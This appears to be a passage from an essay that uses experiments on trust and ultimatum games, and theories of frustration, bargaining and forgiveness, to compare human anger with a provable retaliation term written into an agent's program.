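The threats seem to have worked partly because first movers overestimated the chance of punishment. In the version of the shorter game with $7 for sharing and $17 for grabbing, allowing messages raised sharing from 35% to 63%. Sharing brings in more money than grabbing only if the second mover would punish more than 59% of grabs. After reading their messages, first movers in the shorter game put the chance of punishment at 60% on average. Second movers in this version punished only 31% of grabs, so grabbing brought in almost $12 on average. The first movers who shared may have faced partners who were more likely to punish than the partners of those who grabbed, but the gap between 60% and 31% is large.

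Second movers also punished much less often when revenge cost them more. In the shorter game without messages, they punished 65% of grabs when punishing meant giving up $1, and only 8% when it meant giving up $5. The frustration model predicts a decline, since the θ needed for punishment rises from 1/190 to 1/30. Hirshleifer's idea of a reaction that ignores calculation doesn't fit this result well.

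*Credible Threats* is an unfinished draft, and the evidence from earlier experiments is mixed. In a 2019 draft, *Threats*, Dufwenberg and his co-authors describe studies by Rankin and by Croson and others in which asking for more, or threatening to reject low offers, brought higher offers and was associated with more rejections. But in an experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson, participants carried out only one of the five threats whose conditions were met.

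### Whether expectations matter

If the frustration model is right, people who expected different things should react differently to the same bad offer. In the Virginia Tech experiment, second movers who had more strongly expected the first mover to share were more likely to punish a grab, even after the researchers accounted for threats. A second mover who cared only about money or fair shares would have no reason to let her earlier expectation affect her choice, because the first mover had already grabbed.

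Sanfey changed expectations directly in a 2009 ultimatum experiment that Battigalli and colleagues describe. Students told that a typical offer was $4 or $5 rejected low offers more often than students told that it was $1 or $2. This is better evidence because the researcher chose what to tell each group. But knowing what others usually offer may also change what people consider fair. *Threats and Anger* (Battigalli, 2025) reports that in an experiment designed to test the model, the model fitted men's behaviour better, while anger at unfairness better explained women's.

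Frustration alone can't explain whom people punish. In the simplest version of the model, a frustrated person becomes hostile to everyone, including bystanders. Some evidence supports this. Card and Dahl found that police receive more reports of husbands assaulting their wives when local football teams lose games they were favoured to win. But Persson found that people deprived of money by bad luck were frustrated and still did not take it out on a passive bystander.

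People do sometimes punish someone for bad luck if that person had a choice. Battigalli and colleagues cite an experiment by Gurdal and others in which an agent could invest someone's money safely or take a risk with it. When the agent took the risk, many investors punished the agent only if it turned out badly, although the decision was the same either way.

In another version of the model, people blame others only for harm they intended. This seems more reasonable but undermines deterrence. If the second mover is certain that the first mover meant to share, she will treat a grab as an accident and forgive it, so he can grab safely. This conclusion assumes that she never changes her mind about what he meant to do, an assumption that Battigalli and his co-authors find questionable. Still, retaliation terms that excuse accidents face a milder version of the same problem.

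### Anger as bargaining

In 2009, Aaron Sell, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that anger evolved to get better treatment from others. According to *Strength is negatively associated with depression*, which summarises their theory, an angry person harms the offender or withholds benefits from him so that he will give more weight to the angry person's interests in future.

*A neurocomputational variable on welfare tradeoffs explains the function and form* expresses this weight in an inequality. Someone will do a thing that benefits him by b and costs you c if

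b > w × c

where w is how much he values your welfare compared with his own. Suppose that taking the last seat on a bus benefits him by 4 and costs you 6. If w is 0.5, he takes the seat, because 4 is more than 3. If your anger raises w to 0.8, he leaves it next time, because 4 is less than 4.8.

On this account, you should get angry when an act shows that w is low. If he had a broken leg and the seat benefited him by 10, he might take it even if he valued your welfare more than his own. You would then have less reason to be angry, although you would still have to stand and might be just as disappointed.

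Deterrence requires the opposite, because the more an offender stands to gain, the more harm it takes to deter him. A retaliation term should therefore be stronger when temptation is greater. In the frustration model, too, a larger gain for the offender makes punishing him more attractive. On this point the evidence favours the bargaining theory. *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations* reports a replication of all the predictions that Sell and others had tested with short stories, including some that varied how much the offender gained. However, the participants only rated their anger at imagined events and didn't have to give up anything for revenge.

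The bargaining theory also predicts that people with more power to hurt or help others will get angry more easily. *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model* describes a study by Sell and others in which American college men with more upper-body strength were more prone to anger, felt entitled to more and reported winning more conflicts. Among women, physical attractiveness was associated with the same traits, but strength was not.

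This is harder to explain if anger exists to make threats believable when carrying them out would hurt the person making them. In the trust game, a Self that gives up more for each unit of harm it does to Other needs a larger v to deter Other, so weak people should need more anger than strong ones. But the game leaves out the danger that the offender will hit back, which may make anger too risky for weak people. The correlations would also appear if strong people had learnt that getting angry works for them.

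### Revenge and forgiveness

Michael McCullough, Robert Kurzban and Benjamin Tabak argued in 2013 that revenge and forgiveness both evolved to stop others from exploiting you again. According to *To Blame or to Forgive?*, revenge makes further exploitation less profitable, whereas forgiveness keeps a useful relationship going and can make it more valuable to the offender. *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness* notes that animals of many social species also retaliate against those that harm them.

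If this is right, revenge brings a benefit after the injury, so an avenger doesn't need a commitment to make it worthwhile. It also means people should forgive when revenge would destroy something more valuable. Suppose Self and Other expect to play ten more trust games, and revenge would end their relationship. If Self thinks Other will cooperate 80% of the time once forgiven, it expects 0.6 from each game, or 6 in total, and should forgive. If Self thinks the figure is only 40%, it expects to lose by trusting Other again, so it has nothing to gain by forgiving him.

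Predictable forgiveness weakens deterrence. If Other knows that Self will forgive him, he can betray Self once, get 2 instead of 1, and still keep the relationship. An apology has the same problem if it requires no sacrifice. Since betrayal gains Other 1, the prospect of apologising could deter him only if he had to give up more than 1 in compensation. The bargaining theory instead suggests judging an apology by whether it shows that Other will give Self's interests more weight from now on.

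Experiments with strangers can't settle which of these theories is right about what anger evolved to do. Punishing a stranger you'll never meet again can't improve how he treats you, but a commitment to retaliate requires it. In the Virginia Tech experiment, people punished about 30% of grabs by partners they couldn't identify, which looks like evidence for commitment. But if anger evolved in small groups, where offenders usually came back and others heard what had happened, people may punish strangers out of habit.

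### Anger and a provable term side by side

The comparison below assumes that the agent with the retaliation term can show others its program and prove that the program will act.

| | Human anger | Provable retaliation term |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Disappointment, disregard for one's interests or a wrong; sometimes bad luck | Whatever acts the term's definition covers |
| Size | Varies with expectations, the price of revenge and perhaps strength | Follows a formula that others can inspect |
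| Visibility | Faces show current anger but give only weak clues to who will retaliate | Others can check it before they act |
| Ease of faking | Easy for some people in short encounters, harder in long ones | Hard if the proof is sound |
| Duration | Weakens with time | Lasts until something changes it |
| Apology or accident | Either may soften it, but not reliably | Neither matters unless the definition includes it |
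| Control by its owner | People can work themselves up or calm themselves down, within limits | An agent that can edit its program can change or remove it, unless it is locked |

Like a retaliation term, anger changes what its owner wants after a wrong, and it deters only people who can foresee it. Both can also make their owner carry out a punishment that harms the owner and brings it no benefit, as happened in the 15% of Virginia Tech games where both players got nothing.

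Other people can wear anger down. In the frustration model, someone who has come to expect bad treatment stops resisting it. With θ at 0.05, a second mover accepts every grab if she thinks the chance of sharing is below 35%, so a first mover who grabbed often enough could teach her to put up with it. By contrast, a retaliation term that responds to the grab itself would punish the hundredth grab as severely as the first. But the participants at Virginia Tech did not become resigned like this. First movers shared 41% of the time in the first five rounds and 60% in the last five.

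Anger is also poor support for a threat that takes a long time to carry out. People retaliate less when they have to wait first, and Battigalli cites an experiment by Gneezy and Imas and a later theoretical paper on this effect. Anger may be enough to support a threat to shout at someone, but a threat to pursue a lawsuit for three years needs some other support. In Gneezy and Imas's experiment, angry people also did better in a contest of strength and worse in one that required clear thinking. A retaliation term changes what an agent wants without making it reason worse, so the agent can still plan an effective punishment.

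People's limited control over their anger can be an advantage. Someone who has just been betrayed can't get rid of the desire for revenge at will, and others know this from their own experience. An agent that can edit its program has to prove that it won't remove its retaliation term between the betrayal and the punishment.

Battigalli and colleagues ask whether a rational person who could adjust θ, for example by taking an anger management class, would want to raise or lower it. They leave the question open, but one of their theorems suggests an answer. In two-player games where one player acts and the other responds, a responder prone to anger never gets less money in equilibrium than one who cares only about money, and sometimes gets more. So she would have no reason to lower θ and might want to raise it.

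This result assumes that the first mover knows how prone to anger the second mover is. Battigalli and his co-authors defend the assumption by citing the Tilburg study of faces, but the observers there were right only about 55% of the time. As with a retaliation term, a high θ does her no good if he can't see it, and it makes accidental grabs, which the theorem leaves out, more harmful.
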